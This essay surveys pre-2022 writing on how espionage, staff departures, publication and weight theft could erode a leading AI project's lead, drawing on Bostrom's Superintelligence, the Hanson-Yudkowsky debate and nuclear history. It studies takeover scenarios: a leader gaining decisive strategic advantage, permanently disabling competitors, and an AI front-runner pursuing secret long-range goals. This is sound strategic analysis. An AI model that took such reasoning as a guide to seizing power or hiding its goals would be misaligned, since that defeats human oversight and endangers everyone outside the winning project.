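# Espionage and leaks as threats to a leading AI project's lead in strategic writing before 2022

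## What a lead is, and the ways it can be lost

Between about 2008 and 2021, a small group of philosophers, economists and AI researchers tried to work out what would happen if one organisation came close to building very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone else did. Several of them worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Much of their reasoning depended on how far ahead that organisation would be and how quickly others could catch up by reading its papers, hiring its staff, copying its products or spying on it.

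The leading project is the company, laboratory or state programme closest to very powerful AI at a given time. A follower is any project behind it that is trying to catch up, and the lead is the gap between the leading project and its nearest follower. Projects could vary widely in size. In 2011 two researchers on the risks of AI, Shulman and Armstrong, imagined a government launching an "AI Manhattan Project", after the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), did not rule out a lone hacker. He also distinguished the people who build a system from the people who control the project. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators, while the American government controlled it through the army. The number of builders matters a good deal for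 secrecy, because any of them who knows something useful can talk, take another job or pass papers to a foreign service.

A lead can be measured in time, as how long the nearest follower needs to reach the leader's current position, or in capability, as how much better the leader's system is than the follower's at the same moment. When progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. If capability doubles every year, a rival six months behind has a system about 70 per cent as capable as the leader's. If it doubles every month, the rival's system is only one sixty-fourth as capable. Shulman and Armstrong based their case on this effect, arguing that rivals a few months behind could be many technological generations behind.

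### What a lead was good for

More dramatically, a project could use its lead to dictate the future. An AI able to do AI research could help design a better successor, which could help design a still better one, and so on. These writers called the result an intelligence explosion. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. Bostrom calls it fast if it takes hours to weeks, slow if it takes years or decades, and moderate if it falls in between. A project that got through takeoff well before its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. It could then form a singleton, a world order with a single global decision-making agency. In Bostrom's usage, a world democracy would count as a singleton, and so would a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement.

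Shulman and Armstrong gave the military version of the argument. One generation of better weapons was unlikely to let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival, but a gap of many generations might, and an intelligence explosion could open such a gap within months. However, KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, wrote that even an AI that outperformed the rest of humanity combined might give nobody a decisive advantage if different parties controlled its copies. She thought this was the usual outcome for new technologies.

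Whether an early lead lasts is still in dispute. A recent report by RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes two positions on artificial general intelligence. The first is that rivals invest and imitate, so early advantages wear away, and the main uncertainty is how fast. The second is that this technology differs from earlier ones in ways that would let a leader entrench itself permanently.

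A lead could also give a project time for safety work. Bostrom's "control problem" is the problem of designing AI systems that do what their designers intend, and part of the solution may have to wait until the system is nearly finished. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, supposed that the control work takes six months after the rest of the AI is fully functional. A project a year ahead can stop to do the work and still be in front, but one three months ahead may lose the lead to a less careful project. He also considered a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, in which case the leader needs a lead in capability large enough to make up for the slowdown. Shulman and Armstrong similarly hoped that a leader with a decisive advantage could enforce safety rules on everyone and so get a chance to "go slow" afterwards.

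These two uses conflict, because a gap wide enough to let a careful project pause is also wide enough, if takeoff is quick, to let a careless or selfish one take over. Bostrom acknowledged that a tighter race removes the option of pausing but also makes it less likely that a small group gains control of the future, and he noted that Elon Musk and OpenAI's other founders had given spreading AI power as one of their motives. Whether a spy who narrows a lead does harm or good therefore depends on who is in front and what they would have done with the time.

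### What a rival could obtain, and by which route

A rival might want five things. An algorithmic insight is an idea about how to build or train an AI system, and one person can carry it in their head. Code is the programs that implement such ideas. Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Together with the code to run them, they make up the working system, and anyone who gains access to the file can copy it. Data are the text, images and other records that a system learns from. The fifth is knowledge of how far the leader has got. This knowledge includes no techniques, but a follower can learn from it which approaches succeed and whether to hurry. Bostrom observed that merely demonstrating that an invention is feasible can encourage others to develop it independently.

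Diffusion is the spread of a technique from its originator to others by any route, lawful or not. Espionage is deliberate, covert taking by a rival or a state. Leakage is the escape of information without a spy, through departing staff, talk, carelessness or unauthorised release. Reverse engineering is studying a product to work out how its maker built it. Its modern form is distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs and gains capability without access to weights or code. Independent rediscovery requires no contact with the leader. The table sets the routes against the items and gives departing staff their own row because they mostly take what they remember.

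| Route | Algorithmic insight | Code | Model weights | Data | How far the leader has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Yes | If released | If released | If released | Yes |
| Staff who move | Yes | From memory, in outline | No | Sources and methods, not the files | Yes |
| Other leaks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Espionage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse engineering | In part | No | No, but distillation copies some capability | In part | Yes, for released products |
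| Independent rediscovery | Yes | An equivalent | No, the rival trains its own | An equivalent | No |

Every route gives rivals at least some of the leader's algorithmic insights. Weights reach a rival only if the leader releases them or somebody gets the files out, so a project that guards its weights perfectly can still lose ideas whenever a researcher resigns. The early texts did not distinguish sharply between insights and weights. Bostrom's 2016 list of things a developer can be open about covers source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, with no separate entry for weights.

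A rival that gets hold of something must also be able to use it. Bostrom noted that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have an effective monopoly for a while even after telling everyone. Economists call what the copier needs "absorptive capacity", and Bostrom gave building it as one reason firms do original research even when they cannot keep the results to themselves.

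These writers kept returning to the precedent of the atomic bomb, where the lead was lost by several routes at once. Shulman and Armstrong listed the first tests of the first five nuclear powers: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Britain had taken part in the Manhattan Project by formal agreement, while the Soviet Union had spies inside it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021), an online essay drawing lessons from the case, explains that historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway estimated that without espionage the Soviet Union would probably have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did. Michael Gordin left open whether the Soviets saved any time at all, because they checked and rechecked what they received, though he granted that they saved themselves a great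 deal of uncertainty. The essay leans towards Holloway's view because checking a design should be easier than deriving a new one, but it allows that his figure looks like a subjective guess.

Holloway also explained that the stolen material was useful because Soviet physics was already strong enough to exploit it, an example of absorptive capacity. Even with a bomb design, the Soviet Union still had to produce fissile material, whereas a stolen set of weights is a finished product that needs only computers to run. In 2014, a reader commenting on KatjaGrace's summary made a similar point, writing that a state that quits a nuclear-sharing scheme must build reactors, but one that quits a shared AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives.

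### The texts

Nine documents carry most of the argument.

- 2008: The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now MIRI, debate on a blog whether one AI project could outrun the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) later published the exchange as a book, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.
- 2009: Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, asks how far the history of nuclear weapons is a guide to machine intelligence.
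- 2011: Shulman and Armstrong outline an AI arms race in which the winner may take everything.
- 2013: Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in "Racing to the Precipice", put such a race into a mathematical model.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears, with a chapter on whether the front-runner will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- 2016: Bostrom takes up the strategic effects of openness.
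- 2018: MIRI announces that its results will stay internal unless it decides to release them, a policy it calls "nondisclosed-by-default".
- 2019: Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that even a gradual takeoff could let one project win outright. In his own *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he later called one of the post's key arguments flawed and offered a repaired version.
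- 2021: *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* asks what the Manhattan Project's spies imply for AI.

### How open the laboratories were

For most of this period the leading laboratories kept few secrets. Bostrom described their practice in 2016 as "a high but not maximal degree of openness". Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at technical conferences and posted it on public preprint servers before peer review. Sometimes they also released the code, which made the work easier for outsiders to replicate and build on. All four companies had also released machine-learning platforms under open-source licences. Staff and interns took ideas with them when they moved. OpenAI, then newly founded, had made openness part of its brand.

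Many other firms were more secretive, particularly those whose work was closer to applications. Even the open laboratories were far from fully open. Bostrom noted that none of them ran webcams and microphones around the clock so that outsiders could listen in on research conversations, or hired out employees as consultants to other groups working on similar problems.

Whatever laboratories thought about the progress of science, they had a reason to let their researchers publish, because they would have lost recruits if they had stopped allowing it. Researchers wanted to publish to build a reputation with peers and future employers. This wish was probably strongest among the most capable young people, who had the most to gain from showing what they could do.

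Bostrom expected the release of further existing work to have only a small effect in the short run because so much was already public. By the same reasoning, a spy inside one of these laboratories in 2016 would probably have obtained little beyond unreleased code, private data sets and early notice of the next paper. Bostrom wrote that when everybody has the same algorithms, projects differ mainly in data and computing power. A spy can copy data, but a follower short of computing power still has to buy or build its own.

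## How copying narrows a lead, and what might protect it, in Bostrom's Superintelligence

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion," Bostrom considers how fast takeoff would be. In chapter 5 he asks whether a takeoff of a given speed would let one project pull far ahead or many advance together (p. 78). He answers that if takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts, but if it lasts decades, several could go through it side by side. He adds that the gap also depends on how fast the leader's advantage spreads to everyone else.

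### The headwind

A leader will struggle to build and keep a large lead if followers can easily copy its ideas. The leader pays for the research, including the dead ends, and followers get the results for less. Bostrom calls this a headwind and expects it to be strongest where the law protects intellectual property weakly (p. 79). Apart from copying, a leader also risks expropriation, taxation and a forced break-up under competition law.

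Bostrom does not say how the copying happens. His passage on the headwind does not distinguish between a published paper, a rival's analysis of a product, a departing engineer and a stolen file, although a leader would need a different defence against each.

The leader's disadvantage from being copied need not keep growing as the gap widens. Bostrom compares the situation to a bicycle race, in which a cyclist riding close behind another is sheltered from the wind, but one who drops too far back loses that shelter. Similarly, a follower just behind the leader can copy each advance as it appears, while one far behind may be unable to use what it learns. Copying would therefore help followers less once the gap passed a certain size, and the lead would become easier to hold. A spy would be most useful to a rival still close enough to understand the stolen information.

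Bostrom doesn't estimate how far behind a project must fall before it can no longer benefit from the leader's progress. He supports the idea with an endnote (p. 275) citing research on the diffusion of technology, with the example that consumer products tend to spread more slowly in developing countries. But rich and poor countries differ in income, schooling and infrastructure all at once. Two AI laboratories that hire from the same universities and rent the same kinds of computer differ much less, so one may have to fall very far behind the other before it stops benefiting.

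### What might protect a large lead

Bostrom names four things that could shelter a leader, all of them on page 79.

A lead might survive copying if the gap in understanding and capability has grown so large that followers can no longer absorb the leader's advances. It might also survive if the leader has moved to a more advanced technical platform, so that its later innovations do not work on the older platforms its rivals use. For example, if a leader develops a training method that works only on a new kind of chip, a rival without the chip could read a full description of the method and gain nothing from it for the time being. Both protections would work against spies as well as readers of journals, because the lead can survive even if the secret gets out.

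Later research on weapons gives this idea more support than Bostrom's endnote does. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2018, *International Security*) disputes the common view that a state coming from behind can close a military gap cheaply by using the leader's research. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but China has struggled to bring its jet fighters up to the American standard. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to an exponential increase in the complexity of military technology. They argue that the performance of the best weapons has become so hard to reproduce that this difficulty offsets the effects of globalisation and better communications.

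Their finding is in tension with another part of the same chapter. Bostrom wrote that knowledge has spread around the globe faster and faster over long stretches of history, narrowing the gaps between leaders and their nearest followers (p. 80), and that globalisation and increased surveillance might narrow them further (p. 82). If complexity now slows that spread, the trend he described may have stopped for some technologies. It is unclear whether AI is one of them. A stealth fighter is hard to copy partly because building it to the right standard takes an industry, which even a complete set of drawings does not supply. An AI system also depends on an industry, the one that makes its chips, but a thief can take the finished system. The comparison with fighters therefore fits a rival who steals ideas better than one who steals the system.

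The third protection is active defence. A leader who is "sufficiently pre-eminent" might be able to stop information leaking from its research programmes and sensitive sites, or to sabotage its competitors' work. Bostrom does not explain how a large lead would help an organisation keep its secrets. Perhaps it could buy better security, or use its own advanced systems to watch its staff and networks. As he states it, though, only a leader who is already far ahead has this protection, and he does not say how such a leader kept its secrets while its lead was still modest.

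The longest-held secret in the chapter is silk (p. 80). China kept a monopoly on production for over two thousand years. Anyone who revealed the techniques, or took silkworms or their eggs out of the country, faced death, a threat few companies could come close to matching. Around AD 300 a Japanese expedition is said to have captured some eggs along with four young women, whom their captors forced to explain the craft. Bostrom warns in a note (p. 275) that the story may be too good to be true. If it is roughly right, the thieves needed both the eggs and people who knew what to do with them, and it took a raid to get them.

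The last protection would apply if the front-runner were itself an AI system. People who work for human organisations have interests of their own, which creates what economists call agency problems. An engineer may want a higher salary elsewhere, dislike the management, or need money. These problems tend to get worse as an organisation grows, and Bostrom lists the difficulty of keeping trade secrets among them. The modules of an AI system need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole. Such a system would have no unhappy employees for a competitor to poach or bribe, and it could pursue secret long-range goals more easily than a company or an army.

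Bostrom qualifies this in the notes. A seed AI, his term for an early system able to improve itself, "could be especially easy to steal", since it is software that someone could send over a network or carry out on a portable memory device (p. 275). This removes much of the protection described in the main text. Loyal modules protect against betrayal from inside the system, but a thief can copy the files without their cooperation. The thief would also get the complete system at once, whereas a human informant in a conventional project can usually pass on only what he or she has seen.

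Loyalty within the system also doesn't make its owners loyal to one another. Bostrom writes that conspirators who are about to take power have to fear one another, while a single unified AI would not have this problem (p. 89). In a note he concedes that the problem may apply to a group of people who control the AI (p. 277). He was thinking of a faction that overthrows its partners, but people who have fallen out with their partners can also take what they know to a rival or hand over the passwords.

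### The technology races

Bostrom looks at history to get a sense of how large the gaps between projects usually are. Some of the oldest lags are very long. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, but Europeans mastered it only in the eighteenth century. He then turns to six twentieth-century technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both thought important for military or symbolic reasons (pp. 80–81). The dates below come from his table, and the gaps, which he calls very approximate, come from the accompanying text. An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile, and MIRV is a technology that lets one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets.

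| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
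| ICBM | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 |
| MIRV | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

From these he infers that lags of "a few months to a few years" are typical of strategically significant projects (p. 79). The figures are consistent with that, but three of the six gaps are four months or less and the other three are three years or more. Six cases are too few to tell which group a new technology would join. The countries in third place were far slower, arriving between five and 42 years after the first, and even then Britain's ICBM entry counts Polaris missiles that it bought from the United States (p. 275).

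In the fusion row, a gap of 36 months does not fit the dates 1952 and 1953. Bostrom explains in a note (p. 275) that the Soviet test of 1953 was the first with fusion reactions, but that the first "true" fusion bomb, in which most of the power came from fusion, followed in 1955. The American test took place in November 1952, so the gap is about nine months counting the earlier Soviet device and three years counting the later one. The table gives the 1953 date, while the text uses the 1955 one. Bostrom says such gaps are often "somewhat arbitrary" because they depend on what one counts as an equivalent capability (p. 275). The same problem would arise for any two AI projects whose systems were good at different things.

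The gaps also do not show how long a leader could have stayed ahead if it had kept its secrets. Bostrom notes that in many cases the laggard benefited from espionage and from publicly available information (p. 80). He does not say which cases, or by how much, but the Soviet fission bomb is the obvious candidate. The low end of Holloway's estimate is that spies saved that programme about two years, a figure the Federation of American Scientists (1994) also cited. If so, the 49-month gap would have been roughly 73 months without them. The gaps already include the effects of spying and of the fear of falling behind, which spurred the laggard on. This makes them a better guide than they first appear, because Bostrom does not need to assume that anybody's secrets were safe.

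It is unclear how well bombs and rockets stand in for AI. When KatjaGrace asked her reading group about this in 2014, one participant answered that space projects were mostly displays, and that bombs and other military technology deserved more weight. Without the two space rows, the gaps are 4, 36, 49 and 60 months, so a larger share of them run to years.

Bostrom thought that mathematical inventions might be a closer match for AI, because using them requires no new physical infrastructure (p. 80). His example is public-key cryptography, a family of methods that lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Academics published the two central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers at the British government's communications security group had known them since the early 1970s (p. 82). The British kept the ideas secret, but academics still worked them out independently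 within a few years. If AI resembles this case, even perfect secrecy would protect a lead for only as long as independent discovery takes.

Large software projects might resemble AI projects more closely, but Bostrom found it hard to give crisp examples of their lags because companies release software in instalments and competing products seldom do exactly the same things (p. 82). His table therefore covers the technologies that were easiest to date and omits software. KatjaGrace listed the gaps between modern software projects as a topic that somebody should investigate.

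Bostrom also doubted that lags could shrink to zero unless the projects deliberately coordinated. Some will happen to have better staff, leadership or infrastructure, or will stumble on better ideas, and a rival may need many months to switch to a superior approach even if it can watch the leader closely (p. 82). In a note he sketched a simple statistical model in which each project's finishing time is a random draw from a bell curve (p. 275). The expected gap between first and second then depends on how widely the times spread and how many projects are running. With a standard deviation of one year, the expected gap is about thirteen and a half months for two projects, eight months for five, six and a half for ten, and a little over four for a hundred. Adding projects therefore shrinks the expected lead only slowly, and Bostrom thought that a technology rarely has more than a handful of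 serious contenders anyway.

These figures assume that the draws are independent, meaning that no project's progress affects any other's. Copying breaks that assumption. If every advance by the leader also helps the others, the projects finish closer together than the model predicts.

### A six-month lead against three takeoffs

Bostrom then compares these historical gaps with the length of a takeoff. They are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one (p. 80), and he concludes that two projects are highly unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time but highly likely to overlap in a slow one. For a moderate takeoff, "it could easily go either way" (p. 82).

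Even if projects overlap, Bostrom still has to ask how many will emerge close enough together that none can dominate. His answer depends on the crossover, which chapter 4 defines as the point after which a system's own work, rather than people's, mainly drives its further improvement (p. 63). Before the crossover, progress depends on how much skilled effort the project and the outside world put in. Afterwards, that effort grows with the system's ability, so each improvement helps produce the next one faster.

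Bostrom returns to the cyclists to show how faster progress can widen a lead. Two of them are climbing a steep hill, one some way behind the other. When the leader reaches the top and speeds down the far side, the distance between them grows because the follower is still climbing (p. 82). The follower is still the same number of minutes behind, but, as Shulman and Armstrong had argued, a fixed lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability once progress speeds up.

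In Bostrom's own example, the takeoff lasts one year and the leader is six months ahead. A project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, which marks the end of the takeoff. The follower starts in month six, so the two takeoffs overlap for half a year, but the leader finishes in month twelve, three months before the follower reaches its crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and the opportunity to permanently disable its competitors (pp. 82–83).

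The example becomes a general rule if the crossover stays three-quarters of the way through the takeoff. For a takeoff of length *T* and a lead of *L*, the leader finishes at *T* and the follower reaches its crossover at *L* + ¾*T*. The leader therefore finishes before the follower's crossover whenever *L* is greater than a quarter of *T*. The table applies this rule to a six-month lead and three takeoffs, counting from when the leader starts.

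| Length of takeoff | Leader finishes | Follower starts | Follower reaches crossover | Lead needed to finish before that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Week 2 | Week 26 | Week 27½ | 3½ days |
| Nine months | Month 9 | Month 6 | Month 12¾ | 2¼ months |
| Ten years | Year 10 | Month 6 | Year 8 | 2½ years |

In the two-week takeoff, the leader finishes more than five months before the follower begins. Every historical gap, including the single month in human spaceflight, would have been long enough for the leader to finish before the follower began. Spies could change the outcome only if, before the takeoff started, they cut the six-month lead to a few days, because after that they would have no time to steal anything useful.

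The race is closer in the nine-month takeoff. The two projects overlap for three months, and the leader finishes three and three-quarter months before the follower reaches its crossover. A rival that closed more than that much of the gap, by any means, would be past its own crossover when the leader finished. Five of the six historical gaps exceed the threshold of two and a quarter months, but two of those five are four months long and exceed it by less than two months, so a modest amount of spying would matter here.

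In the ten-year case, a six-month lead is too little. The follower passes its crossover two years before the leader finishes, and finishes six months after it. The remaining gap in capability depends on how fast capability grows in the final stretch. If the follower's capability doubles ten times, or grows about a thousandfold, in the two and a half years between its crossover and its finish, each doubling takes three months. When the leader finishes, the follower is then two doublings behind, with a system a quarter as capable. That might be a serious advantage in a war, but Bostrom would not expect it to be overwhelming. A lead of three years or more would clear the ten-year threshold, and half of the races in his table produced one. If the proportions of his example also held for slow takeoffs, slow takeoffs would be less safe from domination by one project than his first analysis on page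 78 implies.

The example also leaves out the headwind that the chapter opened with. The follower takes nine months to climb from human level to the crossover, exactly as long as the leader did, although it could learn from what the leader has done. If copying cut that to six months, the follower would reach its crossover in month twelve, just as the leader finished, and the three-month margin would be gone. Bostrom might reply that the leader would have stopped its leaks by then, or that the follower could not use what it learned, but he does not say so, and either reply would depend on the protections from page 79, which are not guaranteed to be working at that point.

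The rest depends on whether progress speeds up after the crossover. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely favourable review of the book, thought that Bostrom had hardly settled the matter. He reported an objection from Katja Grace, who ran the reading group and had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster afterwards. If extra effort adds little speed, then a machine that supplies the effort itself may not cause a rapid rise. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could improve its system vastly faster than the rest of the world, since innovation comes from many places. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, suggested that growing complexity might become a barrier to progress. If they are right, the leader's progress never speeds up much, and a six-month lead stays roughly as valuable as it was at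 the start.

### Secrecy before the crossover

The protection Bostrom describes most fully, the loyalty of an AI's own parts, arrives late. He says the problems of human organisations, including the difficulty of keeping trade secrets, would presumably limit a machine intelligence project "so long as it is operated by humans" (p. 79). In his one-year example, the leader depends mainly on people for the first nine months. In a ten-year takeoff with the same proportions, it would depend on them for seven and a half years, long enough for much of the staff to leave and work for somebody else. People also manage the project throughout the period before the takeoff, when it builds up its lead.

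Bostrom mostly assumes that AI projects will leak about as much as earlier strategic projects did. His argument doesn't require perfect secrecy, since the leaders in his table faced spies and published a good deal but still kept leads of between one month and five years. If AI projects leak at a similar rate, we should expect a lead of that size at the start of a takeoff, and the rest of his argument follows from the takeoff's speed.

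In chapter 4, Bostrom writes that developments in a moderate takeoff might stay secret as they unfold, known only to a small group of insiders, as in a covert state military programme (p. 64). He thought companies and small teams could be clandestine too. In chapter 5, he notes that a small project is more likely to make the final breakthrough if most of the earlier progress in the field has appeared in the open literature or as open-source software (p. 83). A spy would have a great deal to steal from a covert programme, but few people to steal it from. In an open field there would be less to steal because most of the value is already public, and the last idea may come from anywhere.

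There are reasons to think that an AI company would leak more than the programmes in the table. Those races were between states, and the leader and its nearest follower were Cold War enemies. An AI researcher at an American company, unlike a Soviet rocket engineer, can legally move to a competitor and take along everything he or she remembers. The historical gaps therefore leave out almost entirely what is probably the most common way ideas travel between firms. The governments in the table could also classify their research and imprison people who gave it away, whereas the AI companies of Bostrom's time were publishing much of theirs.

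The superpowers, however, had large intelligence services working to close the gaps and could spend a good part of a national economy on catching up. Most companies that fall behind lack such resources. Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's summary, doubted that a small group could stay ahead, since new technologies usually spread and the rest of the world does more research.

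For rival AI firms in one country, a lead of a few months, the short end of Bostrom's range, looks more likely than the long end. His argument is also most sensitive to theft when the lead is that short. With a four-month lead and a one-year takeoff, the leader would have only a month to spare before the follower reached its crossover. A thief who copied the leader's working system in month nine would bring the follower level just as rapid growth was about to begin.

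## Whether one project could keep its advances to itself

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of their 2008 blog posts, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about copying between projects, which Bostrom's six-month example left out. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself from obscurity to world power within weeks. Hanson expected any rapid growth to involve the whole AI industry, because projects would buy, copy and build on one another's improvements.

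### Hanson's case for sharing

Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. The company keeps its main improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked readers what would persuade them to invest.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team gave the computer mouse its first public showing, in San Francisco, and also demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never claimed that he would take over the world, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software from the future would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that a good tool depends on thousands of small insights,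 which usually accumulate in a large community of toolmakers and users. If so, a company working in secret would miss most of the insights it needs.

On 16 November Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest, using lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. One was leaks, because the more competitors can learn about each other's efforts, the more they copy the best and the smaller the gaps between them. Another was shared standards, because a firm that builds things the same way as its rival can make more sense of what leaks. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced much smaller gaps between winners and losers than the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated every other. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily in farming and industry.

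In his view, leaks were a protection, and anyone who feared that one competitor would dominate the others should want more of whatever narrowed the gaps between them. On 5 December he added that projects could agree to share information or buy shares in each other, so that the losers would own part of the winner. Distrust might prevent such deals, but leaks and common standards would reduce the inequality without anyone's agreement.

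### Yudkowsky's case for improvements staying put

Yudkowsky agreed with everything on Hanson's list but gave most of his attention to other factors, especially how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to produce more. He also thought people share less when they are racing for one enormous prize. He wrote that Engelbart was more likely to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values were to cooperate.

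Yudkowsky made his main argument on 3 December. A programmer writing a new chess program could get a database of stored games, but not a database of what another program had learned from them, because each system stored its knowledge in its own way. He imagined two AIs that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further knowledge on it, so they end up, in effect, thinking in different languages, even if both run the same source code. AIs of different designs would find it even harder to exchange knowledge, so it would be easier for each to relearn from the raw examples. Cheaper computing would make relearning more attractive.

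Improvements to code had the same problem. An AI could change its own program far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with a different program. General ideas, such as a new algorithm for a task that many systems perform, would be easier to share, but Yudkowsky observed that only a few algorithms had ever come into general use. A system that could understand such an idea and build it into its own code would also already be able to do AI research, and he expected the rapid takeoff to have started by then. Before that point, each system would keep its own improvements and the further improvements they made possible.

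In Yudkowsky's account, the leading project doesn't need secrecy to keep its lead. Rivals could know about an advance, and even have a copy of the changed code, and still be unable to fit the change into their own systems.

Hanson replied on 6 December that academics neglected compatibility because they were more interested in writing papers than in building real systems, while commercial software developers already tried much harder to match standards and share sources. New technologies usually start out in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle into a standard one. He also thought it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. When Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby wasn't an example of this, Hanson answered that babies inherit a good deal of guidance about which patterns to look for,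 and that parents also tell them many things. An AI would likewise need to inherit large amounts of knowledge, and a project that shared improvements with others would accumulate it faster than one that started from scratch.

### How many insights, and who could carry them

By 7 December Hanson thought the dispute depended on which kind of improvement matters. He divided a system into "content", its many small and separable features, and "architecture", the few choices that shape the rest. If AIs improve mostly by gaining content, and developers follow common standards, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

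Hanson thought a project would need a dense run of powerful architectural insights to race ahead alone. Twenty insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness and so giving just enough help to find the next, would make the system about a million times as effective, but he thought even that was nowhere near enough. He had seen no sign of such a run in AI research, only endless variations on a few old ideas. KatjaGrace quoted him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. Yudkowsky agreed that much depended on how far the problem reduced to large insights.

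Neither of them discussed what their answers implied about espionage and leaks. If progress comes from thousands of small details, a departing employee can take only a fraction of them, and a rival has to keep copying to keep up. If it comes from twenty deep insights, one well-placed researcher could explain them all to a new employer in an afternoon. A project that pulled ahead in the way Yudkowsky expected would therefore have the most to lose from a single leak, unless he was also right that rivals could not use what they heard.

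Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about later systems. Most leading language models are variants of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, so developers have converged on a common architecture much as Hanson expected. But as Yudkowsky expected, a developer with a different model usually gathers similar text and trains its own, and rarely takes learned knowledge directly from a competitor's weights. He didn't foresee that such systems would express what they know in ordinary language, which lets a rival train on their answers. The two systems can represent an apple differently inside, because they already use the same words for it.

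### A follower with the leader's code

Yudkowsky's barriers apply to parts of a system, so they would not stop a rival from taking the whole system and running it unchanged. That possibility came up six years later, when KatjaGrace's group discussed Bostrom's claim that even a rival watching closely might need many months to switch approach (p. 82). A reader called Larks asked why a rival who had the leader's code couldn't run it as soon as he noticed the leader doing so. The leader could disguise the code or guard its main computers more carefully. But Larks thought that anyone who could monitor a competitor that well was probably a government, which could afford a team to reverse-engineer whatever it found.

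Another member, pcm, pointed out that Bostrom had said nothing about access to code. Larks conceded that Bostrom perhaps meant less close monitoring. Years later a third reader, DanielFilan, gave two reasons why even a rival with the code might be delayed. The rival might take a while to accept that its own technology would not overtake the leader's, and the code might not work properly on its computers if they differed from the leader's.

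How good these answers are depends on what the follower has. A follower with only an idea, picked up from a conversation or an intercepted message, knows what to try, which can save months of failed experiments. It must still write the code, collect the data and train a system, so Bostrom's "many months" is plausible, particularly if the follower has built its laboratory around a different approach.

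Having the code shortens this, but by less than Larks supposed if the system is one that learns. Such a system does almost nothing useful before it is trained. The follower still has to train it, which may take months on many specialised chips, and DanielFilan's point about computers matters most at this stage.

Larks is nearly right if the follower has the weights as well as the code, since running a finished model generally takes far less computing power than training it. The follower can run the stolen system alongside its own and compare them, so it doesn't first have to decide that its own approach has failed. Having to admit defeat would delay a follower for long only if switching took a lot of resources.

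Computing power would still separate the leader from a project that stole its system. Yudkowsky noted in a 2008 comment that many people can use a good design at once, whereas an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can keep other AIs off them. A leader with ten times as many chips as the thief can run ten times as many copies of the same system, and if those copies do AI research, the leader will probably move ahead again. The stolen version also starts to go out of date immediately, so the thief has to learn to improve it or steal the next one.

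### Christiano's argument from size

In KatjaGrace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts small groups' prospects because larger groups will overtake a small one unless its technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size.

He expected the small group to share the technology for its own benefit, so his argument does not involve spies. A technology becomes more useful as more people use it, so its inventors will normally sell or lease it. KatjaGrace made a similar point using the example of writing. Writing seems an excellent candidate for something that speeds up all further progress, but a lone inventor would still probably have gained little by hoarding it in the hope of seizing power.

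War complicates the sale of AI advances, since a sale may strengthen an enemy. But Christiano expected allies to share with one another even in wartime, until at most a handful of factions remained. He concluded that anyone who thought AI would give a small group a decisive advantage had to explain why AI was unlike other technologies.

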